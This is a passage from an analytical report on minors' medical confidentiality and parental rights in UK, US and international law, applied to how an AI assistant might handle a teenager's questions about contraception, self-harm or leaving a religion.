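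Ms Axon also relied on the right to family life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. The judge held that once a child is mature enough to decide, a parent keeps a right to be notified only if the child wishes it. Taylor (2007), in *Reversing the retreat from Gillick*, describes the judgment as a strong defence of children's confidentiality. But *Adolescent Consent and Confidentiality in the UK* (2009) says the judge's reasoning could cause problems if courts extend it to minors who refuse treatment. The same article distinguishes competence to consent to treatment from competence to decide about disclosure. This distinction matters in ordinary cases too, because a 15-year-old may understand the pill well but badly misjudge how her mother would react to hearing about it.

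The decision extended Lord Fraser's conditions for doctors to cover infections and abortion. It also made the first condition stricter by requiring the young person to understand all aspects of the advice, including its possible adverse consequences.

### When a British doctor may tell someone

The GMC's guidance gives a practical reason for applying the same duty of confidentiality to children as to adults. Without trust, young people might not see a doctor at all, or might leave out facts the doctor needs.

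The GMC nevertheless tells doctors to disclose information without a young patient's agreement when this is necessary to protect the patient or someone else from death or serious harm. It gives abuse, serious addiction and self-harm as examples. Doctors must also disclose information when a statute or a court requires it. They can skip the usual advance warning to the patient if it would increase the danger.

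Under the guidance, doctors should usually share information about sexual activity involving a child under 13. With older patients, they should treat force, bribery, a partner in a position of trust, or a large gap in age or power as warning signs. Doctors may need to know who the partner is to judge this, but they may lose the patient's trust by asking. An assistant takes the same risk if it asks the 15-year-old in the contraception case about a partner's age.

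A child who lacks the capacity to consent may also ask the doctor not to tell the parents. The doctor should try to persuade the child to involve one of them. If the child refuses, the doctor can tell the parents when necessary in the child's best interests, for instance so they can make an important decision about care. Younger children therefore have confidentiality too, but a doctor can override it more easily.

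The doctor may inform someone other than a parent, such as the police or social services in cases of abuse. For other serious risks, the guidance refers to an appropriate person or authority. Young people with capacity can usually prevent their parents from seeing their health records, and Scottish law presumes that capacity from the age of 12, as the GMC notes. But the GMC also says that children are usually happy for doctors to share information with their parents, who may need it to manage a special diet or regular medication.

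### Parents and medical records in the United States

American federal law begins with the parent. The privacy rule made under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, gives patients a right to see their records and lets a "personal representative" exercise that right for them. According to guidance from HHS, the federal health department, a minor's representative is usually a parent, because parents usually make the child's medical decisions. There are three exceptions, each limited to the care in question:

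- The minor consents to a service for which the law does not require a parent's consent.
- A court, or someone else whom the law authorises, makes the decision instead of the parent.
- The parent agrees that the minor and the provider may have a confidential relationship.

In the first exception, confidentiality follows from the power to consent, so the American rule ties the two together more closely than English law does. But a parent who agrees to let a doctor speak privately with a 12-year-old gives the child confidentiality without the power to consent. A minor who can consent may also lack confidentiality, because state law overrides the federal exceptions where it expressly lets providers tell parents, as in Texas. State law also overrides them where it expressly forbids providers to tell parents. If state law doesn't address the question, a licensed health professional decides whether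 the parent sees the record. A provider may also decline to treat a parent as the representative after reasonably concluding that the parent may be abusing the child or that access could endanger the child.

*The HIPAA Privacy Rule and Parental Access to Minor Children's Medical Records* (2025), a letter to providers from the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), made parents' access to these records an enforcement priority and threatened fines. In one of its examples, a 16-year-old is treated for a sexually transmitted infection in a state that allows this without parental consent. The clinic might be able to withhold the record of that treatment from the parent, depending on state law, but not the rest of the file. In another, a 13-year-old lives in a state where parents must consent to all care for patients under 15, and the clinic cannot require the child's permission before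 giving the parent access. The letter also told providers to change patient portals whose default settings wrongly shut parents out. The UNC School of Government's *Unpacking HHS's Announcement on Parental Consent, HIPAA, and Access to Medical Records* points out that none of this changed the law, only how HHS means to enforce it.

Kime (2026) reports in *DoD restores parental access to teens' medical records* that since 18 November 2026, service members' children aged 13 to 18 have been able to let their parents view their records in the military health system's online portal. This leaves the choice with the teenager, which the letter forbids for the 13-year-old in its example.

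A revised federal rule will soon give parents who qualify as representatives faster access to records. The rule takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*. Pennic (2026) explains in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that it cuts the time providers have to answer a request from 30 days to 15, and that providers must comply about six months after it takes effect.

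Even when a clinic keeps a minor's care secret, billing can reveal it to a parent. American insurers commonly send the policyholder, often a parent, an "explanation of benefits" that lists the patient, the provider and the service. Under the federal rule, a patient can ask the insurer to write to a different address if disclosure could put them in danger. A patient who pays the full price can also ask the provider not to tell the insurer, but few 15-year-olds can afford to. California now requires insurers to send letters about sensitive care directly to minors who have the right to consent to that care.

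The risk that parents will find out may keep some young people from seeking sexual health care. *Confidentiality Issues and Use of Sexually Transmitted Disease Services* (Leichliter, Copen and Dittus, 2017) uses a national survey of sexually experienced Americans who were either 15 to 17, or 18 to 25 and on a parent's insurance. About 13% overall and 23% of the 15- to 17-year-olds said they would not seek this care because their parents might find out. Among the young women, 17% of those with this worry had been tested for chlamydia in the past year, compared with 39% of the others. The worry may not explain the whole gap, since the two groups may differ in other ways.

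### What happens when parents might find out

*Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances on Adolescents' Willingness to Disclose Information and Seek Future Health Care* (Ford et al., 1997) reports the best-known experiment, which randomly assigned 562 students at three California high schools to hear one of three recordings of a doctor's appointment. Depending on the recording, the doctor promised complete confidentiality, promised it with exceptions, or did not mention it.

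When the doctor promised confidentiality, with or without exceptions, 47% of students said they would be willing to discuss sex, drugs and mental health with that doctor, compared with 39% when the doctor made no promise. The effect on willingness to return was larger, rising from 53% with no promise to 62% with the limited promise and 72% with the complete one. Students told about the exceptions were therefore less willing to return than those promised complete confidentiality, but more willing than those promised nothing. The students were imagining themselves as patients, so the trial measured intentions, not actual visits.

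In *Effect of Mandatory Parental Notification on Adolescent Girls' Use of Sexual Health Care Services*, Reddy, Fleming and Swain (2002) surveyed 950 girls under 18 who were patients at Planned Parenthood clinics in Wisconsin. They asked about a stricter rule, under which the clinic would have to tell parents about prescribed contraceptives. In response, 47% said they would stop using all of the clinic's sexual health services, and another 12% said they would delay or give up some of them. Some said they would put off tests for infections, although the rule did not cover tests. But girls who choose a confidential clinic probably care more about secrecy than most, and people don't always do what they say they will.

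In a larger American survey, the answer depended heavily on the family. *Adolescents' Reports of Parental Knowledge of Adolescents' Use of Sexual Health Services* (Jones, Purcell and colleagues, 2005) questioned 1,526 girls at 79 clinics. Sixty per cent said a parent already knew about their visits. Of these girls, 79% said they would still come for prescribed contraception if clinics had to notify parents, compared with only 30% of girls whose parents did not know. Hardly any said their only response would be to stop having sex. A notification rule would drive away many girls who don't talk to their parents about their visits, while changing little for the rest.

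It is harder to show that staying away harms health. *Fertility and Parental Consent for Minors to Receive Contraceptives* (Zavodny, 2004) studied a single Illinois county that began requiring parental consent in 1998, and found that births to teenagers then rose as a share of all births, relative to nearby counties. But *The Economics of Family Planning and Underage Conceptions* (Paton, 2002) found no evidence in British regional data that family planning services reduced conceptions or abortions among under-16s. The research therefore supports only a tentative conclusion about pregnancy, although the conclusion about attendance is firm.

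Parents' involvement also has measurable benefits, though for sexual health they look small. *Parent-Adolescent Sexual Communication and Adolescent Safer Sex Behavior* (Widman and colleagues, 2016) pooled 52 studies with about 25,000 adolescents. Those who talked with their parents about sex were slightly more likely to use condoms or contraception (r = 0.10). The link was stronger for girls and for conversations with mothers. Families mostly chose to have these conversations, so the result is weak evidence about the effects of a doctor's phone call that the teenager tried to prevent.

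Parents very often don't know about their child's self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and this is more dangerous than with most other secrets. Jones, Boyd and colleagues (2019) interviewed more than 5,000 young people aged 11 to 17 and their parents for *Parent-Adolescent Agreement About Adolescents' Suicidal Thoughts*. Half the parents of those who had thought of killing themselves did not know.

*Association of the Youth-Nominated Support Team Intervention for Suicidal Adolescents With 11- to 14-Year Mortality Outcomes* (King et al., 2019) provides evidence that adults can help. In this trial, suicidal teenagers in hospital nominated adults they trusted, and the researchers coached those adults to support them. Of the 448 patients, 2 assigned to the programme had died 11 to 14 years later, compared with 13 who received the usual care. The deaths are too few for a precise estimate. The trial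 also doesn't show that informing parents against a teenager's wishes works, because the teenagers chose the adults, with their parents' approval.

### What child helplines promise

Helplines are a closer comparison for an AI assistant than doctors, who can examine and treat a patient. A helpline counsellor, like an AI assistant, can only talk with a child, often without knowing the child's name. Helplines' promises about confidentiality differ.

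Childline, a British service for people under 19, promises to keep what a child says confidential. It makes exceptions when someone's life is in immediate danger, when the child is being hurt by someone in a position of trust with access to other children, such as a teacher, and when the child is seriously harming someone else. Its staff may then contact the emergency services or social workers. If there is no immediate threat to life, a child who tells Childline about abuse at home can often decide what happens next, whereas a doctor would usually have to share the information.

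Australia's Kids Helpline, which serves people aged 5 to 25, also offers confidentiality with limits. If its counsellors believe a caller or someone else is at risk of serious harm, they may contact the police, an ambulance or child protection services. Germany's Nummer gegen Kummer relies much more on anonymity. Its telephone counsellors do not see the caller's number, so they can generally send help only if the child tells them where.

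All three keep ordinary worries from parents. When they break confidence, they mainly contact emergency or child protection services, so they don't have to guess whether the parents are part of the problem. But this approach requires staff who can judge danger and services that will respond. An AI company that copied Childline's promise without such staff would offer much less.

*Telephone Counselling for Adolescent Suicide Prevention* (King, Nurcombe and colleagues, 2003) provides some evidence that a conversation can help by itself. Independent raters listened to recordings of 100 calls from suicidal young people to the Australian counselling line and found that the callers' suicidal feelings had eased by the end. The study had no comparison group, and the recordings could not show how the callers were a week later.

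### Does the case for confidentiality extend to an assistant?

The usual argument for confidentiality has three premises:

1. Young people who need help will stay away if their parents might find out.
2. Those who come and speak openly will get help.
3. That help is worth more than what their parents could have done had they known.

These premises and the law built on them don't automatically apply to an AI assistant. Jennifer Oliva explained on Techdirt in September 2026 that HIPAA covers hospitals, physicians, insurers and their business associates, but not the data people create in health apps or internet searches. It probably doesn't cover a consumer chatbot either, unless a hospital or insurer provides it. If HIPAA doesn't cover the chatbot, neither a parent's right to see medical records nor a doctor's duty to protect them would apply to it.

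There is strong evidence that young people avoid sexual health clinics that might tell their parents. Leaving an assistant is even easier, because a teenager who distrusts one chatbot can open another, perhaps a less careful one. The parents would then learn nothing, and the teenager might get worse advice. But a teenager who switches to an equally good source loses little, while one who avoids the only local clinic may go without contraception.

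The experiment by Ford and colleagues suggests that an assistant should explain the limits of its confidentiality before the user discloses anything. It can't truthfully promise complete secrecy, because the company stores the conversation, some developers send safety alerts, and a parent may pick up an unlocked phone. A chat history on a shared family tablet can reveal what a teenager wanted to keep private, as an insurer's letter can.

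Speaking openly to an assistant leads to help less reliably than speaking openly in a clinic. The 15-year-old who wants contraception must still visit a clinic or pharmacy for most kinds. For self-harm, *Shhh please don't tell*, an article on confidentiality in child mental health care, argues that keeping confidence may strengthen the relationship between clinician and patient and keep the young person in contact with the service. That benefit depends on there being a service, and if the 14-year-old finds the chat comforting and tells nobody else, secrecy might delay treatment. An assistant that keeps the conversation private therefore has more reason to help the user reach a human being.

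Whether the benefit of helping a minor outweighs the drawback of the parents not knowing depends on the case. In the contraception case it often will, since accurate information and a confidential clinic can prevent a pregnancy, while parents who find out against their child's wishes may add little. The argument for helping without the parents' knowledge is weaker if the partner is much older or the user seems frightened.

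Secrecy is much harder to defend in the self-harm case. Unlike an assistant, parents can lock away medicines, stay up through the night and take a child to hospital. *Shhh please don't tell* also notes that telling parents or other authorities about a significant risk may help them reduce it. The practice of doctors and helplines supports involving somebody when there is a risk of death or serious injury, but it doesn't show that this person should always be a parent, least of all one who is causing the distress.

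The religion case fits the argument least well. A 16-year-old who wants to read about leaving a religion can get what they need from the assistant right away, without a clinic. The parents usually have no illness or injury to prevent. But they lose the chance to answer their child's doubts, and studies of clinic attendance cannot establish how much that should count.

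## Parents' rights in United States law

American constitutional law gives the parents in the religion case more support than English medical law does. For about a century, the Supreme Court has treated raising one's children as a right that government must respect, and it protects that right most strongly when the parents' reasons are religious. In this report, "parental rights law" means this doctrine and the statutes that protect parents' power to direct a child's upbringing, care or records. Several state legislatures have passed such statutes since 2024. In March 2026, the Court indicated that the Constitution probably also limits what information public schools may withhold from parents.

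### Upbringing, religion and medical decisions

The Constitution does not mention parents. The Fourteenth Amendment bars states from depriving anyone of liberty without due process of law, and judges have read "liberty" to include some rights that the text does not list, a doctrine called substantive due process. The Supreme Court first applied it to parents in *Meyer v. Nebraska* (1923), after Nebraska convicted a teacher at a Lutheran school for teaching a ten-year-old to read German. The Court overturned the conviction, partly because the ban interfered with parents' control over their children's education. Two years later, in *Pierce v. Society of Sisters*, it struck down an Oregon law that would have forced nearly all children into public schools.

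In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), three Amish and Mennonite fathers had refused to send their children, aged 14 and 15, to school after eighth grade because they believed high school would draw the children away from the faith. Wisconsin fined each father five dollars. The Supreme Court held that the fathers' right to the free exercise of religion, combined with their interest in raising their children, outweighed the state's interest in one or two more years of schooling.

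Justice Douglas dissented in part because only one of the children had testified about her own views. He thought a teenager who wanted to go to high school, and perhaps leave the community, should have a say. The majority replied that Wisconsin had prosecuted the parents and that no child in the case had disagreed with them. *Yoder* therefore doesn't settle the religion case, in which the 16-year-old and the parents disagree.

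*Parham v. J.R.* (1979) concerned Georgia parents who placed their children in state mental hospitals. The children's lawyers wanted a formal hearing before each admission. The Court declined to require one, reasoning that the law presumes parents act in their child's interests and that a child's objection does not by itself transfer the decision to the state. But it limited the parents' authority by requiring a neutral person, who could be a hospital doctor, to examine each child and turn away any who did not need to be there.

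### Bellotti and the route through a judge

Twelve days after *Parham*, the Court limited parents' power over abortion. Massachusetts required an unmarried minor to get both parents' consent, and let her ask a judge only after they had refused. *Bellotti v. Baird* (1979) struck the law down by eight votes to one, though no opinion had a majority. Justice Powell, writing for four justices, said states may restrict minors more than adults because minors are vulnerable and often decide badly, and because parents have an important role in raising them. But he thought no parent should have an absolute veto over a decision that the minor could not postpone until adulthood.

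Under his approach, a state that required parental consent also had to let the minor go straight to a judge without first telling her parents. The judge had to authorise the abortion if the minor showed either that she was mature and informed enough to decide with her doctor, or that the abortion was in her best interests. This process, called judicial bypass, had to be quick and protect her anonymity. It resembles an individual assessment of competence, except that a judge who has never met the girl makes it, and a girl who is not mature can still qualify on the second ground.

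*Bellotti* depended on a constitutional right to abortion, which the Court ended in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022). States that still allow abortion may keep judicial bypass, but the federal Constitution no longer seems to require it. In *Doe v. Uthmeier* (2025), a Florida appeals court went further and held that the state's bypass procedure violated parents' rights under the Fourteenth Amendment because a judge could approve a minor's abortion without notifying her parents or hearing from them. In 1979, Justice Powell had thought the Constitution required that secrecy. The appeals court certified the question to the Florida Supreme Court.

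### Storybooks in Maryland

*Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025) began in Montgomery County, Maryland, where the school board added storybooks with gay and transgender characters to its elementary reading lessons. The board at first let parents take their children out of these lessons, then withdrew the option. Muslim and Christian parents sued. The Supreme Court held, six to three, that the parents were entitled to a temporary order requiring the schools to notify them before these lessons and excuse their children while the case continued.

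Justice Alito, relying on *Yoder*, argued that the books and the guidance for teachers presented certain moral views on marriage and gender as correct, and that young children would find it hard to disagree with a teacher. Justice Sotomayor replied in dissent that children ordinarily meet ideas their parents reject in public school, and that schools could not run if they had to notify parents of every lesson that might offend someone's faith.

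The 16-year-old in the religion case is much older than the pupils in *Mahmoud* and has asked for the material, and both differences weaken the comparison. But if a public school supplies the assistant, parents could argue that *Mahmoud* entitles them to notice of what the assistant will discuss with their children.

### Secrecy in California schools

California told public schools to use pupils' preferred names and pronouns, and to get a pupil's consent before telling parents about the pupil's gender identity. Teachers and parents challenged these policies. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mirabelli v. Bonta* (2026), one couple learned only after their daughter attempted suicide, at the start of eighth grade, that she had been presenting as a boy at school. When another couple asked the principal, he said state law prevented him from answering without the child's consent.

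A district judge ruled for the parents and teachers. He barred schools from misleading parents about their children's gender presentation and required staff to follow parents' directions on names and pronouns. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, suspended his order during the state's appeal. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court restored the order for the parents who objected to the policies, but not for the teachers.

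The unsigned opinion rests on two grounds, the first of which is religion. Some of the parents believed they had a religious duty to raise their children according to their beliefs about sex and gender, and the majority thought that helping a child to transition without the parents' consent interfered with this duty more than the Maryland storybooks had. California therefore had to meet strict scrutiny by showing that the policies served a compelling interest and were narrowly tailored to it. The state cited pupils' safety and privacy as its interest. The majority answered that the policies shut out the people mainly responsible for protecting children, and that the state could protect pupils by withholding information only from parents who would abuse them.

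The second ground, due process, covers parents with no religious objection. The majority read *Parham* as giving parents a right not to be excluded from decisions about their child's mental health. It considered gender dysphoria, distress about one's sex, important to mental health, so hiding signs of it from parents probably violated that right.

The majority extended *Parham* by treating parents' knowledge as part of their power to decide. The Georgia parents already knew the facts and wanted their decision to count, whereas the California parents wanted to know that there was a decision to make. Sue Axon made much the same argument in England in 2006 and lost, but she was challenging doctors' confidentiality, and the California case concerned schools. The California case therefore does not establish that an American parent has a constitutional right to learn what a teenager tells a doctor,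 though parents' lawyers will probably argue that it does.

Justice Barrett, joined by Chief Justice Roberts and Justice Kavanaugh, wrote separately to defend the due process ground. She accepted that judges who recognise rights the Constitution does not list may impose their own values. The Court's safeguard is to recognise only rights that are deeply rooted in the nation's history and essential to ordered liberty. She thought parental rights satisfied existing law, as abortion had not, and noted that neither side had questioned *Meyer*, *Pierce* or *Parham*. She also stressed the word "likely", since the Court was deciding only what should happen during the appeal.

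Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Jackson, objected mainly to the procedure. The Court had acted within weeks, on thin briefing and without oral argument, while the Ninth Circuit was still considering whether to rehear the case. She conceded that California might have violated the Constitution by depriving all parents of important information about their children. But she found it hard to reconcile the majority's confidence about a parental right the Constitution does not list with its hostility to such rights in *Dobbs*. She also pointed to *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), in which parents challenging Tennessee's ban on gender-affirming care for minors had relied on *Pierce* and *Parham* to claim a right to choose the treatment. The Court declined to hear that part of their case.

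Her last example raises a difficulty for the doctrine. If *Parham* protects parents' role in decisions about a child's mental health, it is not obvious why it should protect a parent who wants to stop a child's transition at school but not one who wants medical treatment for the child's transition. One possible answer is that states have long regulated medical treatments for adults as well as children, so a parent can't choose a treatment that no patient may have. But that answer is incomplete, because Tennessee banned these treatments only for minors.

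### After the ruling

Foote v. Ludlow gave the Supreme Court a chance to settle the question after full argument. A Massachusetts school used a pupil's requested name and pronouns and did not tell the parents unless the pupil agreed. The parents objected on moral and scientific grounds, not religious ones. The federal appeals court for New England held that the school had not infringed their rights. On 20 April 2026 the Supreme Court declined to review that decision, as Religion Clause's *Certiorari Denied in Challenge to School Policy on Gender Transitioning Students* (2026) reports. The justices had listed the case for discussion more than a dozen times and gave no reason for declining it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court declines to hear challenge to schools hiding student gender transitions*. Their refusal does not endorse the appeals court's decision, but it left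 the school's victory in place seven weeks after the Court had called a very similar policy probably unconstitutional.

Lower courts have relied heavily on *Mirabelli*. In April the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania let parents seek damages from a school district over a similar policy, describing *Mirabelli* as informative but not conclusive, according to K-12 Dive (2026). In June the Ninth Circuit blocked parts of AB 1955, a California law that barred school districts from requiring staff to tell parents about a pupil's gender identity. *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Portions of AB 1955 SAFETY Act* (2026), by the law firm AALRR, quotes the judges as referring to mandatory disclosure policies "that the Constitution requires", which is firmer than the Supreme Court's "likely". Justice Kagan had predicted that no one would treat *Mirabelli* as provisional. The Justice Department also cited *Mirabelli*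 when it opened investigations into more than 30 school districts in Illinois and four in California.

*Mirabelli* was still before the Ninth Circuit in September 2026. Wickham (2026), in *Coalition urges 9th Circuit to uphold parental rights*, reports that seventeen states, along with lawmakers and advocacy groups, had filed briefs supporting the parents. According to the parents' lawyers, California still argued that parents have no right to the information unless they ask for it. This dispute is narrower than the original one. If staff only had to answer parents' questions, schools could still say nothing to parents who don't ask.

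The Supreme Court was due to hear a related case, *International Partners for Ethical Care v. Ferguson*, on 7 December 2026. It concerns a Washington law on runaways. Licensed shelters must normally contact a runaway's parents, but if the minor is seeking gender-affirming or reproductive care, the shelter instead contacts the state's child welfare department, which must then try in good faith to notify the parents. In *Transgender rights return to the Supreme Court through unexpected question*, Gooding (2026) explains that the justices will decide only whether the parents have standing, meaning a real enough injury to sue. None of their children has run away and used the law. The state reports that in more than three years, shelters have contacted the department over 185 times for other reasons but never about a runaway seeking such care.

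The parents answer that the law reduces their authority as soon as it takes effect. If the Court agrees in broad terms, parents might be able to challenge any law that lets minors consent to treatment, even if no child of theirs has used it, as Washington has warned. Mrs Gillick was in much the same position as these parents when she sued.

### State laws on consent and records

Legislatures can give parents more rights than the Constitution does. The Texas Family Code, for example, has long given parents the right to consent to a child's medical care, with no exception for contraception. Clinics in the federal Title X programme used to serve teenagers without a parent's consent because federal rules required it. In Alexander Deanda's lawsuit, the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, held in March 2024 that the federal statute did not override the Texas consent rule. The court relied on the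 statute's wording and did not decide whether the Constitution gives parents a veto. It let Deanda sue although he did not allege that his daughters had sought contraception.

Texas is stricter than most states about letting minors consent to contraception. Roughly half of states let any minor consent, and most of the others let certain groups do so, such as minors who are married or already have a child. But a minor's right to consent no longer implies a right to keep the care secret from parents, and legislators have deliberately separated the two in several recent statutes.

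The Alabama Legislature's *SB101* (2025) raised the general age of consent to medical care from 14 to 16. Minors of any age can still consent to services that prevent pregnancy or treat sexually transmitted infections. However, the Act forbids healthcare providers to refuse a parent who asks for the child's health information. Its four exceptions cover court orders, police investigations of the parent, reported abuse, and federal confidentiality rules for addiction treatment. None covers care that minors can legally consent to themselves. A 15-year-old in Birmingham can therefore get birth control pills without her mother's agreement, but her mother can still request the record.

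Louisiana reached a similar result in 2026 with a law that the Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest, Act 835 (HB 775)* (2026) summarizes. Previously, a minor who was ill, or believed they were, could consent to treatment, and the doctor could choose whether to inform the parents. Since 1 August, providers have needed the consent of a parent or another responsible adult, with exceptions that include contraceptives and treatment for sexually transmitted infections, but not vaccines against them. The Act repealed the doctor's discretion not to inform parents and lets parents obtain their child's medical records. It also repealed a provision that let schools offer some preventive counselling without parental consent, so a 14-year-old who self-harms has one fewer place to seek help without involving a parent.

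This Act is easy to misread. The Louisiana Legislature's *House Bill No. 775* (2026) marks deleted words with strike-through, which disappears when software extracts the plain text, so the repealed sentence about the doctor's discretion looks as if it were still law. *New Rules for Minor Consent in Louisiana Arrive Aug. 1* (2026), a guide by the law firm Phelps Dunbar, omits contraception from its list of exceptions. A model that learned from either source could give a Louisiana teenager wrong advice, and the two errors would be opposite. The firm also notes that it is unclear how the records rule fits with federal privacy law.

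Idaho has gone furthest. Its 2024 law required parental consent for almost all care of minors and let parents sue. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 860* (2026) softened it. Without a parent's consent, a teacher may now clean a grazed knee, a doctor may test for pregnancy or provide prenatal care, and a minor may use the state's 988 suicide hotline. If the minor is suicidal, the hotline may make one follow-up call within 48 hours to check on safety and encourage the minor to talk to a parent. In the self-harm case, a 14-year-old in Boise can get help in a crisis but would generally need a parent's consent for counselling that might prevent another.

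Idaho law is less clear on contraception. An older statute appears to allow minors to obtain it, and the 2026 amendments neither repealed that statute nor mentioned contraception. *Changes to Idaho's Minor Consent Law* (2026), a guide for providers from the law firm Holland & Hart, says there is an argument that the legislature meant to keep the older statute. But it warns that providers who rely on such laws do so "at their peril". A clinic that reads this is likely to ask for a parent's consent, even if a court might later rule that it isn't required.

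Tennessee's 2024 law did not remove minors' existing powers to consent, because it exempts other statutes and court decisions, such as the one that created the state's mature minor doctrine. But a 2026 amendment reduced minors' privacy by letting parents see hospital records even of care that a minor may arrange alone, including contraception, according to the Tennessee Medical Association's *Final PC 883 (SB 259) Parent Access to Minor Children Records Summary* (2026). A hospital may refuse access only when the health care professional must report abuse and believes that access would probably endanger the minor's life or physical safety.

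The association describes a second exception for 16- and 17-year-olds in mental health treatment. Parents can normally see these patients' prescription and rehabilitation records, but not if the patient has told the professional about suicidal thoughts and the professional thinks an attempt is likely. This is almost the reverse of British practice, where danger is the usual reason to break confidentiality. But the exception concerns access to records, and a professional might still warn a parent of the danger.

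The Idaho and Tennessee laws have the same gap that Justice Kagan saw in the constitutional doctrine. They protect a parent's power to refuse and to know much more strongly than a parent's power to choose. Under both, parents gain no right to treatments that state law denies to the child. Gooding, citing a tracker by the health policy research group KFF, reports that 28 states limited young people's access to gender-affirming care by November 2026.

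### Helping a minor to get an abortion

Idaho and Tennessee also punish some adults who help minors get abortions without their parents' knowledge. Idaho's 2023 law makes it a crime to obtain an abortion or abortion pills for a minor by "recruiting, harboring, or transporting" her, if the adult intends to hide this from her parents. Tennessee passed a similar law in 2024. Both laws can apply even if the abortion would take place in a state where it is legal.

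The ban on recruiting matters most for an assistant, which cannot transport anyone. In *Matsumoto v. Labrador* (2024), the Ninth Circuit let Idaho enforce its bans on harbouring and transporting but blocked its ban on recruiting. The judges reasoned that recruiting could include speech protected by the First Amendment, such as telling a girl about legal abortion services, encouraging her or offering emotional support. One federal judge blocked Tennessee's recruiting ban in September 2024, and another ruled it unconstitutional in July 2025.

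These decisions suggest that a state cannot easily punish a person for truthfully telling a minor where abortion is legal. It is less certain that they protect an assistant's reply, because courts have not settled whether a language model's output is the company's speech. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

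### Is the history as firm as the justices suggest?

Justice Barrett's test makes history decisive, so historians' objections matter. Barbara Bennett Woodhouse argued in *Who Owns the Child?* (1992) that *Meyer* and *Pierce* owe much to an older idea of children as their fathers' property, and that judges have since remembered the two cases as simple victories for freedom. Old cases on medical consent also reached different results. In *Bakker v. Welsh* (1906), a Michigan father sued surgeons after his 17-year-old son, who had gone to hospital with adult relatives, died under anaesthetic. The father lost, although he had not consented. In *Moss v. Rishworth* (1920), a Texas court held a surgeon liable after an 11-year-old died during a tonsil operation that her adult sisters had arranged.

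Such cases weaken any claim that American law always gave parents control over the medical care of older teenagers. They do less to weaken the general right to raise one's children, which the Court has recognised for a century. Judges have less history to rely on as they move from schooling and custody towards a parent's right to be told particular facts.

Clare Huntington and Elizabeth Scott defend parental rights on other grounds in *Conceptualizing Legal Childhood in the Twenty-First Century* (2020). They argue that strong parental rights usually serve children, because parents know them best and because officials who can easily overrule parents tend to do so most in poor and minority families. This defence doesn't depend on what people believed in 1868, and it supports parental control only where that control generally benefits children. Evidence that teenagers avoid clinics that notify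 parents would therefore count against a parental veto on contraception, and Huntington and Scott accept that the law may let minors obtain some care alone.

### What these rights require of a private company

The Fourteenth Amendment restricts the states, and the First Amendment restricts Congress and, as courts apply it, the states as well. Neither governs how a private company treats parents. A company does not become part of the government by serving the public or being heavily regulated, though it may count as a government actor if officials direct the conduct in question. *Mirabelli* therefore gives the parents of a 15-year-old no claim against a developer whose assistant explains contraception to their child without telling them.

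The legal position changes when a public body deploys the assistant. If a California school district offered pupils an assistant and configured it to withhold pupils' gender identity from parents who asked about it, those parents could rely on *Mirabelli* against the district. Tennessee forbids public employees, other than police, from encouraging a child to withhold information from a parent. A school counsellor who told pupils to share their secrets with the school's chatbot might break that rule.

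Statutes can bind private companies too. The first part of Tennessee's *Families' Rights and Responsibilities Act* restricts only government. The second part bars "any other person", expressly including corporations, from knowingly diagnosing a minor's physical ailments or providing psychological or counselling services without a parent's consent. A parent can sue an "entity" that breaks the rule. The Act takes its definitions of these services from the laws that license psychologists and counsellors, so an ordinary answer about contraception probably falls outside it. It is less clear whether the Act covers weeks of therapy-like conversation with a 14-year-old about self-harm. An AI company might argue that it did not know the user was a minor, but that defence would be weaker if the company used age prediction. The Act accepts blanket consent, so the company could also ask parents for it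 when they set up a linked account.

Idaho's consent rule covers any "individual", healthcare provider or government body. Holland & Hart read it as applying to anyone who undertakes to provide healthcare, licensed or not. An AI assistant may not count as an individual, and its developer is not usually a healthcare provider, so Idaho's law is probably harder to apply to AI assistants than Tennessee's.

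A state that went further and required parental consent for information itself would face a First Amendment challenge. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, which the state had defended as a way to help parents. Justice Scalia doubted that a state may punish third parties for conveying protected speech to children just in case their parents disapprove. Accurate material about leaving a religion is plainly protected speech when a bookshop sells it. If courts treat an assistant's answers the same way, American law leaves the developer free to let the assistant answer the 16-year-old without telling the parents.

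## The children's rights treaty and the laws of other regions

The United Nations' *Convention on the Rights of the Child* (1989) is an obvious candidate for a developer seeking a rule that countries outside the United States accept. Its 196 parties, the most of any human rights treaty, include every UN member except the United States. Sutherland (2020), a legal scholar, calls it the gold standard for children's rights. The treaty covers everyone under 18, unless the law of their country sets an earlier age of majority.

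### What the Convention says about parents

Five of its articles bear directly on whether to involve parents:

- Article 3 makes the child's best interests "a primary consideration" for courts, legislatures, public authorities and welfare institutions. It does not mention ordinary businesses.
- Article 5 tells states to respect parents' responsibilities, rights and duties to guide the child.
- Article 12 gives a child who can form views the right to express them on all matters affecting the child. Adults must give those views weight according to the child's age and maturity.
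- Article 16 protects the child from arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy and correspondence.
- Article 18 gives parents the main responsibility for raising the child, and says the child's best interests will be their basic concern.

Article 5 explains how the others fit together. It describes the parents' role as giving "appropriate direction and guidance" while the child exercises the rights in the Convention. This guidance must fit the child's "evolving capacities", so it should change as the child's abilities grow. The child has these rights from the start, and the parents help the child use them. In the religion case, the 16-year-old already has freedom of religion. The parents may argue for their faith, but their role is to advise on a choice that is increasingly the teenager's own.

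The "dwindling right" that Lord Fraser, in *Gillick*, borrowed from an earlier judge is a similar idea, but English law also needs a point at which a doctor can accept the child's consent. Article 5 sets no such point. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child, which monitors the treaty, says in its *Statement on article 5* (2023) that as children learn more, parents should gradually turn direction into reminders and advice, and later into an exchange between equals. The committee also warns against quoting the article's words on parents' rights without the rest of the sentence. It recalls a concern raised during drafting that a treaty protecting the family from the state could give the family arbitrary control over the child.

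Article 5 leaves some room for local custom by including the extended family or community where custom gives them a role, so the person guiding a child may be a grandmother or an uncle. An assistant that suggests "a trusted adult" fits this wording better than one that always suggests "your mum or dad". But custom affects only who guides the child and does not reduce the child's rights.

### Reservations, and the American absence

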